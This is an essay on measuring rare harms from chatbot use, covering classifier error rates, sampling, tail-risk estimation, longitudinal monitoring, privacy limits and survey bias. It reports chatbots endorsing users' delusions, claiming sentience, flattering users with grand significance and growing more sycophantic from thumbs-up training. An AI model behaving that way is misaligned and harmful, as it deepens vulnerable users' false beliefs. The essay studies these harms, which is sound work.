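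Rates differed greatly by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions. The rate was about 5 percent for society and culture and for health, and below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use a product for. Suppose that 1 percent of coding conversations and 8 percent of relationship conversations are risky. A service with nine coding conversations for every relationship conversation would have an overall rate of 1.7 percent, and a service with equal numbers of each would have 4.5 percent, even if the two chatbots behaved identically. Claude's overall rate is thus not a reliable estimate for ChatGPT or a companion app.

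Sharma and colleagues also checked the classifiers against human ratings. The screening stage kept almost 90 percent of conversations with any moderate or severe rating. In the second stage, over 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "severe" from Opus and a "moderate" from a person count as agreement.

That leniency matters for the headline figure of 0.076 percent, which is about 1,140 severe conversations out of 1.5 million. The study's breakdown of reality distortion covers 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, so at least 6,000 were rated only moderate. If Opus had mistakenly rated another 600 moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the severe cases would be errors, and the classifier could still have passed the test. The 600 is hypothetical, but Sharma and colleagues also warn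 against treating their rates as precise.

Some of the classifier's mistakes are visible in the results. When Opus looked for people who treated the chatbot as an authority, it also flagged many who did the opposite and made the chatbot call them "Master". One group of severe cases included comments such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code. A group with moderate potential for distorted action consisted of people asking the chatbot to write complete news articles for publication, which may be bad for readers but is little evidence that the people requesting them have lost control of their lives.

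### Potential and actual harm

Most of these rates measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls patients' prescriptions and shapes their understanding of their health. The doctor could abuse that position, but most patients come to no harm from it. Similarly, a conversation can have a severe potential for distortion even if the user is unaffected by it.

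A distortion counts as "actualised" when the text contains evidence that it happened. For beliefs, the evidence could be a user saying that the chatbot has opened their eyes, or acting on a false belief by ending a relationship or confronting an alleged conspirator. For actions, it is typically a user who sent a message the chatbot had written and then regretted it ("it wasn't me"). Opus found actualised reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations (95 percent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.052), actualised action distortion in 0.018 percent (0.016 to 0.021), and no actualised distortion of value judgements. The 0.048 percent is not a subset of the 0.076 percent, because Opus also looked for actualised distortion in conversations with only moderate potential.

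Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds. A person who acts on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot about it, and most people who had adopted a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended, so they had nothing to complain about. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but a figure is a lower bound only if the misses outnumber the false alarms, and a classifier could easily mistake a polite "this makes so much sense" for a new delusion. The true rate could be higher or lower, even though the confidence intervals are narrow, because they account only for sampling error.

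Even a confirmed case would not show that the chatbot caused the belief. It also would not show how many people were affected, because the study examined each conversation separately and could not link conversations from the same person.

### The trend over time and users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but took place over several months. People also discussed risky subjects more often, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rate rose within those subjects too.

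A change in who leaves ratings could also produce a trend like this. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky, and that 300 of the others are complaints about simple errors. If a better model stops making those errors, the complaints disappear and 50 of the remaining 700 rated conversations are risky. The rate rises from 5 to about 7 percent, although the number of risky conversations hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and don't attribute the trend to any one cause. Actualised distortion also rose in the summer of 2025 but fell again by the end of the period.

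Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to risky conversations, and also to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when the chatbot had led people to actions or value judgements that went against their own values, probably because regret was one of the signs Opus used to identify these cases. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the result suggests that a company can't find delusions by reading user complaints. It also fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, where training on thumbs-up clicks probably made the model more sycophantic.

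### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Suppose that 500 of a million users (0.05 percent) have the signs a classifier is meant to detect. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the classifier flags 400 of them. With a specificity of 99.9 percent, it also flags one in 1,000 of the other 999,500, or about 1,000 people. The company sees about 1,400 flagged users, or 0.14 percent. That is nearly three times the true share, and only 29 percent of the flagged users are real cases.

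If the company knows the error rates, it can work backwards. The share of users flagged is

share flagged = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

and solving this for the true prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0014 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0004 / 0.799, or 0.05 percent, which is the correct answer.

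The correction works well if the specificity is known almost exactly. The next table keeps the share flagged at 0.14 percent and the sensitivity at 80 percent.

| Specificity | Corrected prevalence | Cases per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.175% | 1,750 |
| 99.95% | 0.113% | 1,126 |
| 99.9% | 0.050% | 501 |
| 99.88% | 0.025% | 250 |
| 99.86% | 0% | 0 |
| 99.8% | below zero | impossible |

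If the specificity were 99.86 percent instead of 99.9, the classifier would flag 0.14 percent of users even if none of them had the signs. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the sensitivity were 60 percent instead of 80, the corrected prevalence would be 0.067 percent instead of 0.05.

Measuring specificity this precisely requires a large sample. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, reviewers would have to check the classifier on about 96,000 people who don't have the signs. Even then, the corrected prevalence could range from about 0.025 to 0.075 percent. If a test on 1,000 such people produced no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent by the rule of three, which is more than twice the share of users flagged in the example.

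OpenAI may have corrected its 0.07 percent figure for false alarms, and it would be surprising if none of its 800 million users had psychosis. But if the figure were a raw share of flagged users, a specificity of 99.93 percent would be enough to produce it without any real cases. A change in the figure from one year to the next could also reflect only a change in the classifier.

If a company counts a user as affected when any of their messages is flagged, people who send more messages are more likely to be counted by mistake. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000. Someone who sends 50 messages a week has a 0.05 percent chance of a false alarm, while someone who sends 2,000 has a 2 percent chance. Heavy users would then appear 40 times as likely to show signs of psychosis, even if chatbot use had no effect on anyone and illness had no effect on use. Real errors aren't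 independent, since a novelist with a paranoid narrator might trigger dozens of false alarms in one evening. But researchers should still check how often the classifier wrongly flags healthy heavy users before reporting that heavy users show more signs of illness.

### Checking a sample by hand

Human reviewers can estimate the prevalence without relying on the classifier's error rates. Reading a random sample would be inefficient, because 5,700 users chosen at random from the million in the example would include only about three real cases. A better way is to use the classifier's scores to decide whom to read about. Reviewers take a large fraction of the users with high scores and a small fraction of those with low scores, label all of them in the same way, and then weight each group by its true size. This is called stratified sampling:

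estimated cases = sum over groups of (users in the group × share of the labelled users who are real cases)

Suppose that the classifier sorts the million users into three groups, with the 1,400 flagged users in the top group, and that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Score | Users | Real cases | Users labelled | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,400 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 400 |
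| Middle | 20,000 | 60 | 2,000 | 6 | 60 |
| Low | 978,600 | 40 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

With the same 5,700 labels, the estimate is 460 cases, close to the true 500. False alarms are no longer a problem because reviewers have checked about half of the flagged users and excluded those who were unaffected.

Missed cases are a much bigger source of uncertainty. The 95 percent range is about 370 to 430 cases among the high scores and about 20 to 130 in the middle group. Reviewers found no cases among 3,000 users with low scores, so by the rule of three the rate in that group could be as high as one in 1,000, or about 980 people. The data are therefore compatible with anything from about 400 cases to more than 1,400, and nearly all of that range comes from the low-scoring group.

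Each person labelled in the low group stands for 326 others. The reviewers have about a 12 percent chance of finding one of the 40 real cases there, which would raise the estimate from 460 to 786. To bring the upper limit for this group below 100 people, they would have to read the conversations of about 29,000 low-scoring users without finding a case. So although reviewers should sample a much smaller fraction of the low group, it still needs a large share of their time, and in this example it gets more than half of the labels.

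The missed cases might include people who never write anything that looks like distress. For example, a man convinced that he has uncovered a threat to national security may calmly ask for help with a letter to a minister. A classifier trained on obvious crises would give him a low score, and a test on obvious crises would overstate its sensitivity. One partial solution is to build a second classifier that looks for different signs, such as a single subject taking over all of someone's conversations, and to label more of the users it flags among those the first classifier scored low. Reviewers would still need to read a random sample of the rest.

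Human labels also have limits. Experts disagree, and a reviewer who wrongly labels even one healthy person in 1,000 as a case would add almost 1,000 false cases in the low group, recreating the problem the labels were meant to solve. Companies could have several clinicians read every apparent case from that group, since there would be only a few. Access to conversations is a harder problem. Sharma and colleagues state that nobody viewed user data without permission, which is a reasonable rule, but people who let strangers read their conversations may differ from those who don't. People who believe they are under surveillance seem especially unlikely to agree.

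### Estimating rare outputs before release

All of these methods need conversations that have already happened. Developers would prefer to find out before release that a model sometimes gives dangerous answers, but a model's output is partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo 3 7B, which had the lowest rates, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

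Sampling every question 10,000 times is expensive, so the researchers use a method called importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a steering vector to its internal calculations, the technique that the British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots used. The unsafe version gives harmful answers often. For each answer, they calculate how likely the real model would have been to produce the same words, and weight it accordingly:

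estimated probability = average over the unsafe version's answers of (1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (probability of the answer from the real model / probability from the unsafe version)

If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the real model, the real model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 (½ × 1/5,000). An ordinary sample of 500 answers would have only a 5 percent chance of including a harmful one. Angell and colleagues found that 500 samples from an unsafe version can be enough to estimate a probability of this size, and that the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated questioning. If the two versions are too different, a few answers with very large weights will dominate the average. To prevent this, the researchers mix the unsafe version with the real model, or have the unsafe version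 write only the beginning of each answer. They also tested the method on sycophancy and made-up facts, with 20 leading questions for each.

The wording of a question turned out to matter enormously. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to trick anybody. For one model, Phi-4, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, but a simple rewording raised it to 19 percent. A reassuring result for one version of a question is therefore nearly worthless. What developers need is the spread of risks across many questions, from which they can forecast the worst one that users are likely to ask:

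chance that at least one of n questions exceeds a risk threshold = 1 − (share of questions below the threshold)ⁿ

If one question in 10,000 is above the threshold, 10,000 new questions have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues estimated the spread of risks from 30 percent of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst risks among the other 70 percent. The forecast depends on new questions resembling the old ones. They did in this study because the researchers had split a single collection at random, but new questions from real users may differ from the earlier ones.

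A related proposal is to judge models by their worst answers instead of their average ones. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three language models to score the answers of 11 models, including two of the three judges, to 901 socially sensitive prompts. It then compared the average score with the average for the worst 5 percent of prompts (the tail). The paper reports that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but its table doesn't support this. Whenever two models' tail scores differ by a factor of two, their averages differ by a factor of at least 2.8, and the two measures rank the models in almost the same order. The idea is still sensible, but on these prompts a developer would have made nearly the same choice using the average.

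Abhishek and colleagues say plainly that their scores are not estimates of real-world harm. The same applies to any rate of harmful outputs, because the number of people harmed depends on two other quantities as well:

people harmed ≈ number of risky questions asked × chance of a harmful answer × chance that the answer harms the person

Suppose that people ask risky questions a million times a week, that one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and that one harmful answer in 50 leads to serious harm. Each week, 100 answers would be harmful and two people would be seriously harmed. A test before release estimates only the rate of harmful answers. If vulnerable people ask more often, or believe more of what they read, the same model could harm many more people. Someone who asks 200 times, hoping for a different answer, has about a 2 percent chance of getting a harmful one.

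The formula also misses harmful conversations in which no single answer is harmful. Angell and colleagues tested single questions and suggest simulating users to extend the method to longer exchanges. In the Claude logs, distorted beliefs most often grew because the user asked for agreement, got it, and then made a slightly bigger claim. A judge that scores one answer at a time might pass every answer in such a conversation.

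## Following heavy users over time within privacy limits

A user's beliefs can also grow stronger over weeks, and this may not be visible when conversations are read separately. A man might ask a chatbot in March whether machines can be conscious, in April whether it has feelings, and by June how to preserve its personality when the company updates it. A classifier might rate all three conversations as mild because it doesn't compare them. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, give the similar example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts, whose risk is easier to judge from the trend over many sessions than from any one session.

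Users can also miss the change in their own use. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) generally started using chatbots for reasons other than emotional support, but over time they came to use them for relationship advice, venting and even self-diagnosis, often without noticing. So asking people whether their use has changed is a poor substitute for looking at their logs.

In tests with simulated users, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found that concerning chatbot behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed at low risk, some escalated gradually or after the first turn, and some got worse and then recovered. A single answer from the middle of a conversation could look the same whether the conversation was escalating or recovering.

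### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from the 19 people mentioned earlier. Between September 2025 and January 2026, people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them could upload their logs through an online survey. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions.

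After reading the logs, the team wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. They then used a Gemini model to score how well each code fitted every message, with the three previous messages as context.

| Code | Average share of messages | Participants with at least five such messages |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 18 of 19 |
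| User treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% of user messages | 19 of 19 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% of user messages | 15 of 19 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 19 of 19 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 18 of 19 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 19 of 19 |

The shares are averages across participants, so each person counts equally. The shortest log has only 125 messages, while another contains 31 percent of all the messages and would otherwise dominate the results.

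The shares may be too high. In a random sample of 280 checks, the model applied a code 49 times and the human raters 25 times. Most raters agreed with only 19 of the model's 49. Accuracy varied by code. In a separate count that included more flagged messages, raters agreed with 13 of 14 flagged claims of sentience but only 8 of 12 flagged user delusions.

Romance and claims of sentience tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The baseline is the average across all 19 logs, so part of the increase reflects that some participants had romances with their chatbots and others didn't. Comparing each message with others from the same person would be a fairer test.

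Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at the same relative position. Claims of sentience and grand significance also preceded longer conversations. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69, about 0.04 percent of user messages. Yet one of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. OpenAI estimated a slightly higher rate, 0.05 percent, for all ChatGPT messages, even though this group was chosen for severe harm. The methods differ, but someone can be in great danger while very few of their messages mention it.

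### What a sample chosen for harm can't say about frequency

All 19 people had reported harm, and the researchers had excluded logs without delusions. The study therefore can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users, or how dangerous any particular chatbot behaviour is. For that, one would need

share of exposed users who are harmed = (share of harmed users who were exposed × share of all users who are harmed) / share of all users who were exposed

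In the logs, the chatbot claimed or implied sentience to 18 of the 19 people harmed, or 95 percent. The logs don't show what share of all users receive such claims or what share come to harm. If one in 10,000 users comes to harm and 5 percent of all users receive such claims, about one in 530 of those who receive them comes to harm. If half of all users receive them instead, the figure is about one in 5,300. A comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm would help to estimate how common the claims are. Without one, most people who talk to a chatbot for months may receive similar flattery and never develop a delusion.

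The order of the messages provides some evidence that doesn't depend on frequency. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same logs to estimate how delusional messages affect later ones. In their model, each one raises the odds of another, and the effect fades with every turn:

influence = β × sum over earlier delusional messages of e^(−λ × turns since that message)

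where β is the strength of the influence and λ is how fast it fades. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, which halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was initially weaker but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the stronger of the two. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longest, with a half-life of 2.5 turns. At that rate, an unbroken run of delusional messages builds up to about four times the influence of a single one.

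A model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the logs much better than one in which it didn't. This is evidence, but not proof, that the chatbot did more than echo its users. If a user's growing conviction kept the conversation on one subject, the chatbot's messages would seem to influence each other even if only the user was influencing the conversation. Mehta and colleagues say that only an experiment could settle the question and that deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical.

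### OpenAI's analysis of heavy users

OpenAI could find heavy users across its whole user base rather than rely on volunteers. In the half of their 2025 study that used platform data, Phang and colleagues followed heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud, for about three months. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on any day joined the group and stayed in it. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

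The researchers used automated classifiers to look for 25 emotional cues, such as seeking support, affectionate language or the chatbot's use of a pet name. The heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, and triggered some more than twice as often. The researchers then narrowed the heavy group to about 6,000 people who spoke mostly English. For most cues, most of these people triggered the classifier in less than 1 percent of their conversations, if at all. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations.

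Thanking a chatbot warmly can count as a cue, so the cues are not signs of harm. Among about 400 survey respondents who had spoken mostly English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often. This suggests that the cues measure something real about a person's relationship with ChatGPT.

Phang and colleagues also fitted a trend line for each user with at least 14 days of use. Most trends were flat or falling, but a small group showed more and more emotional cues. The falling trends are hard to interpret because people entered the study on one of their busiest days, and unusually high use tends to drop back afterwards. The researchers note that enrolling people only after they had become heavy users may have biased the results. Because of this late enrollment, the study could also have missed the period when a habit or belief first took hold.

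### Comparing each user with their own past

A monitoring programme could fix some of these problems by sampling people according to how intensely they use the chatbot. It could include, for example, all of the heaviest 0.1 percent of users, a tenth of the next 1 percent and a small random share of everyone else. Weighting each group by its true size would still give estimates for the whole population. Where possible, the programme would also include people's conversations from before they became heavy users.

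Each person would get several weekly scores, such as the share of conversations with signs of a delusion, the share of time spent on one subject and the amount of use at night. Night use matters because it can indicate lost sleep, which can be part of an emerging illness. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) describes a woman who became convinced, after several sleepless days and heavy chatbot use, that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself.

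Long conversations collect more false alarms, so their scores need adjusting. Phang and colleagues suggest scoring a conversation by the chance that a fixed number of its messages, drawn at random, would include at least one flagged message. If 2 of 100 messages are flagged and the draw is 10 messages, the score is 0.19 instead of 1. The disadvantage is that one genuine sign in a very long conversation then counts for little.

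The programme would compare each score with the same person's earlier scores. A novelist whose paranoid narrator produces a steady score of 20 would cause no alarm, while a person who rises from 2 to 20 would. Change-point detection is the search for the moment when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. A common method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable separately:

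new total = old total + (this week's score − usual score) / usual standard deviation − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative

The 0.5 prevents ordinary ups and downs from accumulating. Suppose a user's score is usually 10 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 4, and then rises by one point a week. The alarm sounds when the total passes 5.

| Week | Score | Standard deviations above usual | Running total |
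|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 16 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 17 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 18 | 2.0 | 5.25 |

The alarm sounds in week 8, at a score of 18. A rule requiring a single score three standard deviations above the user's usual score would take until week 12, and a fixed threshold of 50 for everyone would take 40 weeks. The usual score has to come from a fixed early period, because if the programme kept updating it, a slow enough rise in scores would raise it too and could go undetected. The method also can't detect a delusion that was there at the start and never grew.

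False alarms are still a problem. If a stable user's weekly scores follow a bell curve and are independent, CUSUM with these settings gives a false alarm about once every 940 weeks, or 18 years. In a group of 6,000 people, that is about 330 false alarms a year. If six of them developed a delusion that year and the method caught all six, fewer than 2 percent of alarms would be correct, so it would be wrong to restrict someone's account on the basis of an alarm.

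Counting the alarms is more useful. The 6,000 people should produce about six false alarms a week, so 20 in the week after an update would be far more than chance would explain. The company would then need to find out whether its users had changed or only its chatbot. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined four weeks of conversations with AI companions and found that the chatbots' responses drifted, but detected no shift in how vulnerable the users seemed. When a different model relabelled the conversations, the chatbots' "corrective friction" (roughly, pushback) still rose, from 2.9 to 6.0 percent. A monitoring programme should therefore score the user's messages separately from the chatbot's, and rescore old conversations whenever the classifier changes.

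### People who leave, and people who switch

The people who stop using a chatbot may be the most important ones to follow. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot over more than a year. After an update made the chatbot more distant, the user felt rejected, grieved and quit completely. In the company's data, this person would have gone from very heavy use to none, just like a user who had recovered, been hospitalised or died.

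If a study ignores users who leave, the group can seem to improve when no one has. Suppose 90 people have a risk score of 20 and ten have a score of 80, for an average of 26. If the ten leave, the average falls to 20 although nobody is better. A programme could ask people when they join for permission to contact them, or someone they trust, if they stop using the product. It should then try to reach everyone who leaves after an alarm, along with a random sample of the others who leave.

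If 5 percent of the group leave each month, only 54 percent remain after a year. Some of those who leave move to a competitor, where they appear as new users with no history. If one of them has an advanced delusion, the first company records an apparent recovery, and the second mistakes the delusion for the person's normal state. Somebody who talks to two chatbots for three hours a day each may not count as a heavy user of either. The same thing can happen within one company when a person splits their use between two accounts. When a family shares an account, its recorded behavior can change suddenly because a different person has started typing.

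Linking accounts across companies would solve much of the problem of following heavy users over time, but it would also create a detailed record of people's most private conversations. Most users would probably object, with good reason.

### What privacy protections remove

Many privacy methods hide small groups, which researchers need to find when they look for rare harms. One method is a minimum cluster size, a rule against reporting any group with fewer than a certain number of people, since a description of three people might identify one of them. Suppose the minimum is 25. A harm to one in 10,000 people would affect about ten in a sample of 100,000, so the report would leave them out. The company would need a sample of at least 250,000 to expect 25 cases, and several times that to divide them by country or type of delusion.

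The rule also delays the detection of new harms. If a new kind of delusion affects three people in the first month and the number doubles every month, it affects 24 people in the fourth month, still too few to report, and first appears in the fifth month's report, with 48. A company could shorten the delay by merging small groups into broader ones instead of deleting them, or by letting a few reviewers bound by confidentiality see the groups it can't publish.

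Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that published results will be almost the same whether or not any one person's data are included. For every possible result,

chance of the result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × chance of the result without them

and the reverse must also hold. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, one person's data can change the chance of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. The usual way to publish a count is to add random noise with

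standard deviation = √2 / ε

which is about 1.4 when ε is 1. This is harmless to a total of 1,000, because it changes the figure by about 0.1 percent. It is ruinous to a cell of 3, which could easily come out as 0 or 6. Empty cells cause trouble too. Each has a 2.5 percent chance of showing 3 or more, so a table with 1,000 empty cells would contain about 25 apparent clusters of people who don't exist.

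Following people over time requires more noise, because the same person can appear in every weekly count. If a company wants a total ε of 1 for a year of weekly reports, the simplest method gives each week an ε of 1/52, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to about 74. More careful accounting can reduce this, but a weekly count of 3 would still be too noisy to use.

Differential privacy and other protections can limit what a company releases without limiting what it calculates internally. Mehta and colleagues plan to release a yes-or-no label for each message without the text, timestamps or original identifiers, which is enough to rerun their model. But without timestamps, nobody else could check whether a belief grew over an evening or over six months. OpenAI's researchers avoided reading conversations by storing only the classifiers' results, so when a person's emotional cues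 increased, they couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as a bereavement, was the cause.

### On-device scoring and donated logs

With on-device scoring, a program on the user's phone or computer reads the conversations, stores past scores and sends out only a summary, so the text never leaves the device. If the program can read conversations in several chatbot apps, it can also follow someone who switches between them.

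The device can even disguise its answer. When asked whether a user's score has changed sharply, it gives the true answer 73 percent of the time and the opposite answer 27 percent of the time, which satisfies differential privacy at ε = 1. No single answer reveals much, but the company knows the error rate and can correct the total. The corrected total has a standard deviation of about 960 people for a million devices, which would hide 100 real cases. For 1.2 billion devices it is about 33,000, so 120,000 cases would stand out. This method therefore suits only the largest services, although cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum would need much less noise.

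On-device scoring covers only people with a suitable device who leave the program switched on. People who feel watched, as three of the 19 in the delusion study did, may turn it off. A model small enough to run on a phone may also make more mistakes.

In a data donation, people download their own logs and give them to researchers with informed consent. The researchers can read the text, interview the person and combine logs from different companies. López González reports that researchers at UCSF and Stanford University plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, hoping to find markers in the logs that could predict a crisis. Recruiting patients avoids relying on people who have decided for themselves that a chatbot harmed them, but it misses those who never reach a clinic.

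Donors differ from other users in ways that can badly distort an estimated rate of harm. Suppose that 1,000 of a million heavy users have been harmed, and that 5 percent of the harmed users donate their logs, compared with 0.5 percent of the others. The researchers receive 50 logs from harmed users and 4,995 from the rest, so the rate appears to be about 1 percent, ten times the true figure. If people who are still deluded refuse to take part, the estimate could instead be too low. People may also delete embarrassing conversations before donating, or write differently once they know researchers will read their logs.

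A company could measure part of this bias by inviting a random sample of its heavy users to donate their logs. It already has the logs of those who refuse, so it could run the same classifier on both groups and publish the two rates without releasing anyone's text. If the classifier flagged signs of a delusion in 0.1 percent of donors and 0.3 percent of refusers, outside researchers would know that the donated logs understated the problem, at least as that classifier measures it.

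## Asking the public about rare beliefs and experiences

Even a perfect programme for following heavy users would cover only people whose chatbot logs someone holds. Surveys can also reach people who use several companies' chatbots, people who have quit and people who never started. Researchers can use them to ask about offline events, such as leaving a job or cutting off a relative. Family members can answer for someone who has died, is in hospital or sees nothing wrong, even if that person's doctors never recorded any chatbot use.

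The main difficulty is that when an experience is rare, a few careless answers can outnumber all the true ones.

### The arithmetic of careless answers

Suppose that 0.1 percent of people have had a delusion that grew out of conversations with a chatbot. Suppose also that 2 percent of respondents click through the survey without reading it, and that half of them tick "yes". Then

share reporting it = (1 − share careless) × true share + share careless × share of the careless who tick "yes"

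Suppose 0.1 percent of people have had a certain kind of delusion, and 2 percent of survey respondents answer carelessly, half of them choosing "yes". About 1.1 percent of respondents will then report the delusion, and about nine in ten of those reports will be false. Careless "no" answers don't offset this, because hardly any of the careless respondents have had the delusion. If the delusion became twice as common, the reported share would rise only from 1.1 to 1.2 percent. A classifier with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would have the same problem.

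In many online surveys, the share of respondents who answer falsely is probably higher than 2 percent. Opt-in panels are open to anyone and pay a small reward for each completed survey, which attracts people who just want to finish quickly. In February 2022, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 percent of adults under 30 said yes.

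*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a larger Pew test with 11,114 opt-in respondents. Six percent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 10 percent said they had visited the International Space Station. Across these and two similar questions, 18 percent made at least one claim that was almost certainly false.

Survey respondents who give false answers disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers especially want to recruit both groups. This is a problem for research on delusions because schizophrenia and related illnesses typically emerge in the late teens to mid-twenties. A survey could report that AI-associated delusions are concentrated among young users when most of the people reporting them had lied about their age.

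Careless answers can also create a false link between AI use and delusions. Suppose that 5 percent of attentive respondents use a chatbot for hours a day, and that 0.1 percent have had the delusion, whether or not they are heavy users. If the careless 2 percent tick each box half the time, 8.6 percent of apparent heavy users will report the delusion, compared with 0.6 percent of everyone else. Heavy users would then appear about fourteen times as likely to have had the delusion.

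### Support for political violence

Political scientists have faced the same problem in measuring support for political violence. Surveys had suggested that between 8 and 40 percent of Americans supported it, although actual attacks were very rare. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people to find out why. Their median estimate was 2.9 percent, compared with a median of 18.5 percent for the earlier estimates.

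The answer scale partly explained the high estimates of support for violence. One common question asked how far violence was justified, with five options from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers counted four of the five as support. Someone who picked at random would be counted as a supporter 80 percent of the time. If 31 percent of respondents picked at random and nobody actually supported violence, the survey would still show about 25 percent support.

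In the experiments, people read a short news story about an attack, and the researchers asked them which state it happened in. In the first study, about 31 percent got this wrong. Of these disengaged respondents, 38 percent said a driver who had attacked political opponents was justified, compared with 12 percent of those who named the right state. When the story was about a murder, the figures were 34 and 4 percent.

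Removing inattentive respondents closed only part of the gap. On the older, vaguer question about violence for political goals, support in the first study fell from 32 percent among all respondents to 21 percent among engaged ones, still far above 2.9 percent. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the question's wording, since "violence" can mean anything from a scuffle at a protest to an assassination.

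Disengaged respondents also made the link between support for violence and an aggressive personality look stronger than it was, as in the example of heavy AI use. Among all respondents asked the older question, the most aggressive people were 82 percentage points more likely to support violence than the least aggressive. Among engaged respondents asked a more precise question, the difference was 20 points.

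A reasonable objection to discarding disengaged people is that some of them may really hold the view. Westwood and colleagues calculated that if nothing were known about the disengaged group's true opinions, the plausible range for support in one of the murder studies would widen from about 2–4 percent to 1–25 percent. With what they call generous assumptions about that group, they put the maximum at 6.86 percent. The objection is more serious for delusions, because a delusional person who hasn't slept for four days may well fail an attention check.

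### Screening and follow-up interviews

The usual attention check, which tells people to select a particular answer, catches some careless respondents but misses many. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment in which an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories, excluded anyone in its first study who failed one such check. About a fifth of those who remained ignored a second instruction of the same kind. Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024), in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, note that researchers have not agreed on how to use these checks.

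Questions with impossible answers worked better in Pew's test. Before screening, 7 percent of respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. Removing everyone who had claimed something impossible reduced this to 1 percent, which is still ten times the true share in the example above. Pew also tried keeping only respondents it could match to voter records, but this raised the figure to 12 percent, mainly because many honest people had refused to give their names and addresses.

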